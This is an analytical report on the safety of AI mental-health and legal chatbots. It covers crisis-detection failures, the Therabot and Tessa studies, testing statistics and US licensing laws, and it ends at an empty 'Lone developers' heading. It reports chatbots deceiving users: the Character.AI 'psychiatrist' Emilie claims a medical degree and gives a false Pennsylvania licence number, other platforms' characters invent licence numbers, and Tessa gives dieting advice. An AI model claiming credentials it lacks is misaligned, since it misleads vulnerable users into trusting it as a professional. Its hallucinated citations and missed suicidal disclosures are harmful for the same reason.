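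Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, replied that the free app is a self-help tool for adults and not a crisis service. Malinsky's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* also reports her objection that the testers left out the company's separate product for children. Wysa has since worked on the lost safety plans. Her point about adults is weakened by the app's terms, which admit 13-year-olds, and by its failure to ask users their age. The tests do not show how well the app serves adults with mild problems, who may be most of its users. Common Sense Media's institute also takes money from technology companies, including makers of some products it assesses, although it says they do not influence the results.

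The school apps did much better. When testers simulated a crisis, a real person phoned the account's guardian within 15 minutes. Alongside does this by alerting school staff to worrying conversations, but it can miss them too, and once marked a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk. On Sonar, a human coach sends every message and the AI only suggests replies. Koko tried something close to this in 2022, but its helpers were other users. Sonar's coaches have a relevant degree and 40 to 60 hours of training, and licensed clinicians watch their conversations.

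Earkick and Youper disappeared from the app stores before the testers finished. Earkick, with more than 250,000 users, left Apple's store in April 2026. Youper, which had reported a total of more than 3 million users, left both stores late that month, shortly after Common Sense Media sent all five companies its preliminary findings. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the findings caused Youper's departure. Neither company warned its users, referred them elsewhere or explained itself publicly. Far fewer than 3 million people were probably still relying on Youper in April, but some of them would have had nobody else to talk to.

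### Which failures would a professional have caught?

The table sorts the failures by kind. Yara is missing because nothing is known to have gone wrong there.

| Failure | Where it happened | Would training in the field have caught it? | Other skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | AI Doctor, Wysa | Yes, if the professional saw the conversations | Testing, monitoring, storing a user's history |
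| False authority | AI Doctor, DoNotPay | Training wasn't needed | Honest marketing |
| Untested claims | DoNotPay | Partly | Ordinary product testing |
| Leaked data | Brunner's medical practice, Lovable apps | No | Software security |
| No plan for closing | Earkick, Youper | Partly | Planning, money in reserve |

Clinical training matters most for spotting emergencies that a tool has missed. Any doctor who read the reply about jet lag would have stopped the release, while a programmer might have thought it sensible and rather kind. But people who build software have to get such replies to a doctor, by running test cases before release and sampling conversations afterwards. Some of the failures that looked clinical were also software faults, which an engineer would have to fix. In the consumer apps that Common Sense Media tested, for example, a user who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts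 could open a new chat with no record of them.

Whoever labelled the AI Doctor a cardiologist knew that it wasn't one, and the users who made "psychiatrist" characters on the chatbot site Character.AI knew that those weren't psychiatrists. Only some of the untested claims needed an expert to check them. It would take a lawyer to say whether DoNotPay's letters left out an important legal issue, but anyone who typed two different questions into the assault feature would have noticed that it gave both the same answer.

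In the case of data leaks, domain training may even do some harm if patients assume that a system in a doctor's surgery must be safe. Clinicians have an advantage when a service closes, because their professions forbid them to abandon patients, and therapists who retire customarily arrange referrals. A programmer could adopt a similar practice by giving users a month's notice, a list of other services and a way to download their records. These arrangements have to be ready while there is still money to carry them out.

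Koko doesn't fit any of these rows well. Its problem was that nobody independent had reviewed the plan beforehand, and a team of psychologists could have made the same mistake.

Wysa is harder to explain, because it did not lack expertise. Dozens of peer-reviewed papers have studied it, and the US Food and Drug Administration has given it Breakthrough Device status, which speeds up review, for work with adults who have chronic pain and depression. But much of that research followed particular groups of adults, such as orthopaedic patients and people with chronic diseases, and little of it applies to a 13-year-old who is hiding an eating disorder.

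## Does domain expertise make a tool safer?

Rules that reserve this work for people with credentials assume that expertise in a field makes a tool safer. Wysa is one reason to doubt that assumption, but it is hard to test. A good test would give two teams the same model, put clinicians on only one team, and count the harm to each product's users. Nobody seems to have run one. The evidence consists of a few products that experts built, some trials comparing specialist tools with general ones, and a case in which the experts lost control of their own chatbot.

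### Therabot

The best evidence for expertise is Therabot, a therapy chatbot that the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began developing at Dartmouth College in 2019. According to Jacobson, interviewed in Tomasi's *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (2025), more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on it, or roughly 50 years of full-time work; by comparison, the anxiety app's programmer wrote that app's system prompt in an evening.

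Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) explains that a team including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist wrote imitation therapy dialogues and used them to train the chatbot. This training, called fine-tuning, changes the model itself, unlike a system prompt. When a separate program detected signs of crisis in a user's messages, the app offered a button to call emergency services or a hotline.

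*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Participants were randomly assigned either to get Therabot immediately (106 people) or to wait eight weeks (104 people). After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also fell more with Therabot.

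Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% improvement in depression, but that is the change within the Therabot group alone. People on the waiting list also improved, as people who sign up at a low point often do, so studies without a control group are weak evidence that a treatment works. Slingshot AI, which has raised $93 million from investors, published a study in which 300 users of its therapy app Ash improved, but ClearHealthCosts reports that the study had no comparison group.

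A waiting list is still a weak comparison. Heinz and colleagues did not compare Therabot with an ordinary chatbot, so their trial can't show that the 100,000 hours made the difference. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 such products, notes that the trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. The anxiety app accepts anyone who can pay, including people in these groups.

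Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. If the anxiety app's 5,000 subscribers needed help at the same rate, its programmer would have to step in about 700 times for safety and 600 times to correct replies over a period as long as the trial. Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, and nobody knows how it would have done alone. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. More than a year later, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he was still testing whether a machine can do therapy.

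### Tessa

Jacobson also worked on Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Its designers, who included the clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, wrote its replies in advance, and a company called X2AI, later Cass, ran the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of the transcripts. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her.

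Experts had written that reply. They caught it because seven of them read the conversations every month and met to discuss fixes. Over six months they read 52,129 user comments and about 105,000 replies in at most 60 hours, and in the later months they found only a few minor errors. The team then tested Tessa on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a small reduction in worries about weight and shape, which lasted six months, and about double the odds of staying free of an eating disorder. Depression and anxiety did not change.

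The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to the public, and in 2022 Cass upgraded the software so that it could generate new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It suggested losing one or two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

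Cass and NEDA still dispute who knew about the upgrade. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered it, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused. But NEDA had warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder organisation complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks, and Cass says NEDA itself reported a bad generated answer early in 2023.

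Some critics think the original Tessa was never as safe as its designers believed. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that Tessa already used an AI component to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, and blames it for some inappropriate replies. One was a cheerful answer to a user who hated her appearance and had no friends. According to Chan and colleagues, that reply came from a fixed script, and the AI component was part of the repair. So the critics seem to be wrong about what caused this reply, though they are right that scripted chatbots can also do harm.

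Experts designed Tessa, ran a proper trial and read its conversations for months. This did not protect Maxwell, because Cass had changed the software since they studied it. NEDA knew a great deal about eating disorders, and anyone there could have found the fault by asking Tessa the same question Maxwell did.

### Specialist therapy apps against ordinary chatbots

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made the comparison that the Therabot trial lacked. They randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups. One used ChatMind, an app built to deliver solution-focused therapy, a short form of counselling that concentrates on small next steps. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third did neither. Both chatbot groups were supposed to hold nine conversations in three weeks.

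Depression scores fell by similar amounts with ChatMind and ChatGPT, just under half a standard deviation more than in the group without a chatbot. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and its users were less likely to finish all nine sessions (39% against 62%). But the trial was small and designed to detect only a very large effect, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the specialist app. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The result is some evidence about how 2024 models affect mildly unhappy people, but almost none about how they handle emergencies, where a specialist tool ought to be most useful.

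Olisaeloka and colleagues' review offers some evidence that specialist engineering helps. Limbic Care surrounds GPT-4 with software that interprets what users write and steers the conversation, and clinicians rated it higher with this layer than without it. HopeBot ran on GPT-3.5 with a structured prompt for depression screening and no special training. When testers sent it suicidal messages, it offered generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care. The review found the most visible failures in tools that, like HopeBot, relied mainly on prompts. The anxiety app also relies mainly on prompts, though it uses a better model.

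Human raters have begun to score chatbots on the scales they use for therapists. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the chatbots did very well on empathy but worse at fitting a technique to each person. A programmer reading the transcripts would probably notice the empathy but miss the poorly fitted techniques.

### Legal research tools

Law offers a clearer comparison because a citation either supports a statement or doesn't. Established legal publishers sell research tools that search their own databases and pass the results to a model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested three of these tools.

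| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% |
| Westlaw | 41% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% |

In most of the remaining cases the tool hallucinated, meaning that it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that this happened on 17% to 33% of questions, even though some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI had the most expert material behind it, because it drew only on articles by the publisher's own lawyers. When it failed, it usually gave an incomplete answer, which is much safer than a hallucination if the user notices that something is missing.

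Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, put 200 questions from law firms to three specialist legal products, to ChatGPT and to practising lawyers who could use any research source except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the specialist products both averaged 80%. The specialist products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

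The comparison probably overstates how well the specialist tools perform, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The lawyers may also have lost marks because their answers were short. Still, by mid-2025 a specialist legal tool's main advantage was that it showed where its answer came from.

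That matters a lot for the eviction app, because its users file what it writes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. Their best AI system for catching such errors, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the ones they had planted, but its overall score implies that more than half of its alarms were false. A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can look up each flagged citation, but the programmer and the tenant probably can't.

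The programmer also cannot assume that a newer model will fix the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from 2024. It also cites a public list of 2,203 court cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

A tenant also needs to know where to find a person who can help. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models in November 2026 and found that they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. The models were better at explaining the law. Any housing lawyer would know the number of the nearest legal aid office and could have typed it into the prompt.

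### The same model in the hands of the public

Most of these tests ask a tool well-formed questions, but members of the public ask worse ones. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked.

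When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. The models chose the correct next step in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. Users left out symptoms and often failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

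The models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions without being instructed to. But the finding is still relevant to how expertise can help. Doctors learn to take a history because patients leave things out, so a doctor writing a system prompt has reason to make the chatbot ask about travel, medicines and when the pain started. Even so, the doctor would have to watch strangers use the tool to find out whether it worked.

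Tenants are likely to have the same trouble. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms or start from popular misconceptions about the law, and that a model may build its answer on those misconceptions. The paper presents this as plausible but does not measure it. A tenant who believes that a landlord can never evict anyone in winter may get a well-written reply that relies on a rule that doesn't exist in their state.

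### The parts of competence

These cases involve several abilities, and the word "expertise" usually refers to only one of them.

| Part of competence | What it means for the anxiety app | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the field | Telling a good reply from a merely pleasant one | Psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Designing tests | Writing realistic conversations, setting a pass mark, running enough of them | Clinical researchers; software testers know the method but not the cases |
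| Watching the tool in use | Reading conversations, recording harm | Research teams during a trial, few others |
| Handling emergencies | Getting a trained person to a user in danger, at any hour | Clinics, crisis services |
| Securing data | Keeping strangers out of the database | Security engineers |
| Maintaining the tool | Repeating the tests whenever the model or prompt changes | Software engineers, if somebody gave them the tests |

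A psychologist working alone has the first ability and perhaps some of the second, and understands emergencies but has no one to answer the phone at night. The anxiety app's programmer may be able to secure and maintain the app, but a coding agent did much of that work and the programmer may not know enough to check it. Hospitals come closest to having all six abilities, but a hospital department that buys a chatbot from a vendor can end up in the same position as NEDA.

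Most of the 21 teams that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had clinical experts helping with the design, but most reported nobody monitoring the conversations afterwards. Only two had a formal process for recording harm, and none had defined what would count as harm. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) found the same gap in studies of five apps for young people. None of the studies measured harm systematically, and none reported any. One of the apps, Alongside, missed a disclosure of suicidal thoughts in Common Sense Media's tests, although its own study of 116 young people had reported no harm to their mental health.

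Clinicians tend to be involved in designing a tool but not after people start using it. Nearly all of these products would have met a rule that required only a psychologist on the team.

Monitoring takes a lot of staff time, which may explain why it is rare. Tessa's reviewers read about 2,600 lines an hour. The anxiety app's subscribers send a million messages a month and get a million replies, so reading everything at that speed would take about 770 hours a month, the work of five full-time people. It would actually take longer, because Tessa's messages were short texts. Reading one conversation in a hundred would take about eight hours, which a psychologist could do in a day. That sample would be enough to notice that the chatbot gives poor advice about panic attacks, but it would miss almost everyone in immediate danger.

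For those users, the app needs software to flag dangerous messages and a person to respond. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot study in which 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed a call. If 8% of the anxiety app's subscribers did the same, the programmer would have 400 people to check on, many of them at night.

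### How many crises would the anxiety app miss?

The estimate of about five suicidal subscribers a week rested on round numbers. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also gave a more exact estimate, that around 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure leaves out people who only hint and those who say nothing. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that small changes in method can change the result a lot when events are this rare.

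For 5,000 subscribers, 0.15% is an average of 7.5 people a week who show signs of planning suicide. The app has to recognise those signs about 390 times a year, sometimes in the same person in different weeks.

Signs of suicidal intent are probably more common among people who signed up for help with anxiety. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports such signs in 1.2 million people a week out of 160 million users, which would be 0.75%. At that rate the anxiety app would see 37 or 38 people a week. The calculation below uses the lower figure.

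Suppose the app recognises 95% of these cases. It would still miss 5% of 390, or about 20 a year. In each of these, someone would have disclosed a plan and got a breathing exercise. Most people who have such thoughts do not go on to kill themselves, so 20 misses would not mean 20 deaths.

Suppose the programmer wants to know the app's true miss rate before release, writes 60 test conversations in which a user is suicidal, and finds that the app handles all of them properly. This result is good evidence, at the 95% confidence level researchers normally use, that the miss rate is below 5%, but it doesn't support any stronger claim. An app that misses one case in twenty has a 0.95 chance of handling each test, so its chance of handling all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An app that misses one case in fifty would pass all 60 tests about 30% of the time, and would miss about eight people a year.

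Statisticians use the rule of three here. After a run of tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, so 60 tests give 5%. To get down to 1%, or about four misses a year, the programmer needs 300 tests without a failure. To be confident of less than one miss a year, the programmer needs nearly 1,200. If a clinician spends five minutes judging each conversation, 300 tests take 25 hours and 1,200 take 100. The programmer would then have to repeat the tests after every change of model, because the old results, like those of Tessa's trial, would come from software no longer in use.

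The makers of Woebot, a now-closed therapy chatbot, tested a generative version on up to 42 invented users, and it broke none of their rules. By the statistical rule of three, its failure rate could still have been about 7%. In the trial that followed, it gave four undesirable replies, including one that approved of being hungover, but none caused serious harm.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble what real users write, and knowledge of the field is hardest to replace here. A programmer would probably write 60 versions of "I want to kill myself", and any current model should handle those. A psychologist would include less explicit warning signs, such as a user who has been miserable for months, is suddenly calm, and mentions having found a new home for the cat.

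## When is a tool practising without a licence?

No American state would let the programmer behind the anxiety app personally treat people for panic attacks. Whether the programmer may sell software that does something similar depends on how each state defines the work it reserves for licence holders. Legislators wrote most of those definitions with human practitioners in mind, and courts have barely begun to decide how they apply to chatbots.

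### Titles and activities

A licensing law can protect a title or reserve an activity. If a state protects only the title "psychologist", an unlicensed person can't use the word but can still charge people to talk about their problems. If the state reserves the activity, an unlicensed person can't do the work under any name. The developer of an anxiety app can therefore comply with a title law by renaming the app, but a law that reserves the activity could stop the app from discussing anxiety, which would make it useless.

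States generally restrict both the practice of medicine and claims to practise it. Medical practice usually means diagnosing disease, treating it or prescribing for it. In Pennsylvania, only a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title such as "physician" to suggest authority to practise, or suggest that authority in some other way. The last three prohibitions concern claims, so someone can break this law without treating a patient.

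Therapy is harder to restrict to licence holders, because friends, priests and support groups also comfort people in distress. The Maine Legislature (2021) forbids unlicensed people both to practise counselling and to call themselves counsellors. Vermont is less strict and has a roster of psychotherapists who hold no licence. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts them as mental health professionals.

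Practising law usually means applying legal rules to one person's particular problem, which includes advising them and drafting their documents. Courts generally let anyone sell a blank form or a book about eviction. An eviction app that asks about the tenant's own case and writes the reply falls somewhere in between.

### The psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania is testing whether its old medical law applies to Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. Users have made more than 18 million characters. The Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes what one of the department's investigators found on the site.

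The investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already had about 45,500 interactions with Emilie. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

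It then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

The state relies on two sections of its Medical Practice Act. Section 422.10 contains the four prohibitions on practising and claiming to practise. Section 422.38 makes unlicensed practice unlawful and lets the State Board of Medicine ask a court to stop it. The petition treats Emilie's use of the title of psychiatrist and a false licence number as unauthorised practice in itself. It does not allege that Emilie's advice was bad, and Emilie gave hardly any.

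The state also does not have to find an injured patient. Section 422.38 expressly removes that requirement, since licensing is meant to stop unlicensed practice before it harms anyone. A private plaintiff has more to prove. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a pastor who blames ChatGPT's advice for a delay in getting care before a pulmonary embolism. Pennsylvania is asking only for an order to stop, not for money.

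Character Technologies says publicly that its characters are fictional and that it displays notices telling users to treat what they read as fiction. This argument has some merit, since an actor in a hospital drama isn't practising medicine, and the investigator had created a character of his own to talk to the others, so the company can argue that both sides were playing a part. But an actor doesn't offer to assess the viewer for medication, and a notice is weak protection if the chatbot then contradicts it by giving a licence number.

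The petition does not name whoever wrote Emilie's description, and the company is the only defendant. A ruling for the state could make a platform answerable for characters it didn't write. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), published in July, reported that no court had yet ruled, and described the case as a test of whether licensing law can regulate an AI developer itself. Brown (2026), a lawyer, writes in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people.

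Character.AI is not the only platform with this problem. White (2026), in *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when a reporter asked for one. On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description first, so the results there are weak evidence that the companies promote fake doctors, but they do suggest that models given a doctor's role will readily invent a licence number.

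The anxiety app might claim to be a psychologist even though its programmer never called it one. A subscriber will eventually ask, and a model instructed to be warm and reassuring may say yes. The programmer can test for this without clinical training by asking the chatbot in a few hundred different ways whether it has a licence. If it always says no, Pennsylvania would have to argue that the app practises medicine by what it does, which is a much harder case than the one against Emilie.

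### Illinois reserves the conversation

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which bars any individual or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and the word "improve" could cover almost any product for anxious people.

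Licensed professionals can still use AI for office work such as scheduling, billing and routine messages. They can also use it to keep notes, track clients' progress with anonymised data and organise referrals, so long as they take full responsibility for what it does. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

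However, a professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, talk with clients therapeutically, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed. So the anxiety app would still violate the Act if its programmer hired a psychologist to design it, or was a psychologist. Therabot would violate it too. The Act has no exception for research, although Colorado and Vermont do.

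The Act also forbids professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". This arguably covers programs that flag suicidal messages for a clinician, and the anxiety app needs such a program to notice users in danger. The ban may have seemed sensible as a limit on machines that claim to read faces. The Act's list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians, so the position of psychiatrists is unclear.

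The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define a single violation. Illinois has a little under 4% of the US population, so if all 5,000 subscribers to the anxiety app were American, about 190 would probably live there. If each counted as one violation and drew the maximum fine, the programmer would owe $1.9 million, more than three years of the app's gross revenue. A fine that large is unlikely for a first case with no injuries, but the possibility might persuade a sensible programmer to block users in Illinois.

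An exception covers self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". The anxiety app may qualify, since it carries a disclaimer that it is not therapy. A state lawyer would reply that a book of breathing exercises is self-help material, but a chatbot that responds to one person's panic attack provides a service. Both readings seem reasonable, and the wording does not settle which is right.

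Earkick, one of the apps that later disappeared from the stores, at first avoided calling its cartoon panda a therapist, according to Newsday. It adopted the word when users began writing it in reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches, then dropped therapy and medical terms after the Illinois law passed. The company called the law "very muddy" and did not limit access in the state. It could have made these changes in wording without changing the panda's conversations.

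### How many states ban AI therapy?

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists seven states with restrictions: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which passed laws in 2026, and Illinois and Nevada, which passed theirs in 2025. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), published in November, gives the same list. An April map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) instead shows Idaho, Nevada, Utah, Illinois and Tennessee. Timing explains part of the difference, but the map also includes Utah, which allows these chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026).

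The word "ban" is also too strong for some of the seven. The table gives the main rule that each state applies to people outside the licensed professions, and how that rule might affect the anxiety app if its programmer sold it as "self-care, not therapy".

| State | Whom the rule binds | What it forbids | The "self-care" app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Individuals and companies | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Unclear |
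| Rhode Island | Individuals and companies | The same | Unclear |
| Maine | Any person | The same | Unclear |
| Vermont | Corporations and "entities" | Offering mental health services that no professional provides | Unclear, but an individual may escape |
| Nevada | Suppliers of AI systems | Claiming that AI provides mental health care, or programming it to do so | Unclear |
| Colorado | Any person | Presenting AI as therapy, as a therapist's equal, or as similarly confidential | Probably lawful |
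| Tennessee | Developers and deployers | Presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Probably lawful |

Rhode Island and Maine largely followed Illinois. The Rhode Island General Assembly used almost the same sentence to reserve therapy for licensed professionals. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) and Manatt Health both give June 22, 2026 as the law's effective date. Becker's gives January 2027, but seems to have confused it with a separate law on AI companions. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) originally included Illinois's $10,000 fine. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, and Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* now lists violations as possible unfair trade practices and grounds for professional discipline.

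Vermont's lawmakers wanted "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots", according to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026). Yet the ban they passed applies to "a corporation or entity", while Illinois's also applies to individuals. A court might decide that a programmer trading under their own name counts as an entity. If it didn't, the ban would not cover the programmer unless they set up a company. The attorney general can enforce the law, and so can private parties under the state's consumer protection rules.

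Vermont also gives professionals more freedom than Illinois does, letting them use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the mental health services. A professional's involvement therefore helps, but reading one transcript in a hundred would hardly amount to approving all the services.

Colorado's law differs most from its reputation. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) has separate rules for professionals and for everyone else, although Becker's says it prohibits AI therapy chatbots. Professionals may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients unless the professional takes part in real time. Everyone else faces limits on what they claim. They can't suggest that a licensed therapist provides or endorses the AI's output, that the output is equivalent to a therapist's service, that the system provides psychotherapy,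 or that conversations have confidentiality comparable to that of a therapist's office.

The law exempts self-help, coaching, journaling, mood tracking, breathing exercises and even safety planning, provided the tool doesn't diagnose or treat mental disorders and carries a clear disclosure that it is no substitute for clinical care. The programmer could probably sell the anxiety app in Colorado after minor edits, mostly to remove the word "therapist" and any promise that chats are "completely confidential". A Colorado psychologist who set up the same chatbot to treat clients on its own could face discipline. The state is thus stricter with the psychologist, who knows what a dangerous reply looks like, although a psychologist's clients have more reason to expect real treatment.

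Tennessee's law, less than a page long, bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. LexBlog (2026) notes that private parties can sue under it, which may worry a small developer more than a regulator would.

Other states have rules much like Tennessee's but are not on the lists of seven. Georgia and Idaho bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. Nebraska forbids a chatbot service to present itself as designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Counting rules about claims as bans would bring the total above seven, while counting only rules against the service itself would remove Colorado and Tennessee.

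### California's rule on implied licences

California has applied the same idea to health care as a whole. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, makes people who develop or deploy AI subject to the state's older bans on implying that one holds a health licence. It also bans any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice, whether in an AI product's advertising or in how the product works. Each use is a separate violation, which the professional licensing boards can pursue.

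The rule would clearly cover a chatbot like Emilie that gave out a Californian licence number. It is less clear whether it covers a product openly sold as an "AI psychologist", because the maker could argue that nobody would mistake it for a licensed human. Such titles were common in the GPT Store, so many makers would need that argument. The anxiety app can avoid the question by leaving out the titles, the white coat and the "Dr".

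A licence does not help anyone build such a product, except that a psychologist who answers the messages can truthfully say so. A programmer who knows nothing about anxiety can comply by keeping the wording honest.

### Practising law by software

The old rules on practising law are stricter about what a tool does. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The software decided where each of the customer's details belonged, selected the property the customer could protect from creditors, and supplied legal citations. The court held that this was the unauthorised practice of law in California, partly because the software gave customers personal legal advice and partly because the site advertised its legal expertise. The eviction app also picks the relevant law and applies it to a customer's answers.

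Some states have since exempted certain software. Texas excludes it from the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Legislators added the exemption in 1999, after a federal judge had banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer. They had form-filling software in mind, and a court might not extend the exemption to a model that composes a new argument for each tenant. Still, the programmer could put the required statement on every page at no cost, and would have a decent defence.

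North Carolina requires more. Since 2016 it has exempted websites that produce legal documents from a customer's answers, but only if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed each blank template. The company must also register with the State Bar, give its legal name and physical address, and accept liability. This is one of the few American rules that require a qualified person to check the product and a named business to take responsibility for it. Unfortunately, it doesn't fit a foundation model. The eviction app's model writes each document afresh, so the programmer has no templates to show the lawyer, only a system prompt and some samples. The programmer could rebuild the app around a dozen reviewed templates and let the model fill in only the facts. That would make the app less flexible but probably much safer.

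A suit filed in March 2026 raises the licensing question more directly than the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which was about advertising. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America had settled a disability claim with a woman who later doubted her own lawyer's advice. According to the insurer's complaint, filed in federal court in Chicago, she put the lawyer's explanation into ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the settled case and to draft many further filings. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence in Illinois, interfering with the settlement and abusing the court process. It is seeking about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI has said the complaint has no merit.

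The case is unusual because the plaintiff is the user's opponent, not someone who received legal advice from a chatbot. OpenAI can also argue that it sells a general tool and that the user decided what to file. That defence would be much weaker for the eviction app, which exists to write court papers and charges for each one. If Nippon Life won, landlords' lawyers would have an obvious reason to sue the app's maker whenever a tenant used it to file a string of hopeless motions.

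### Lone developers

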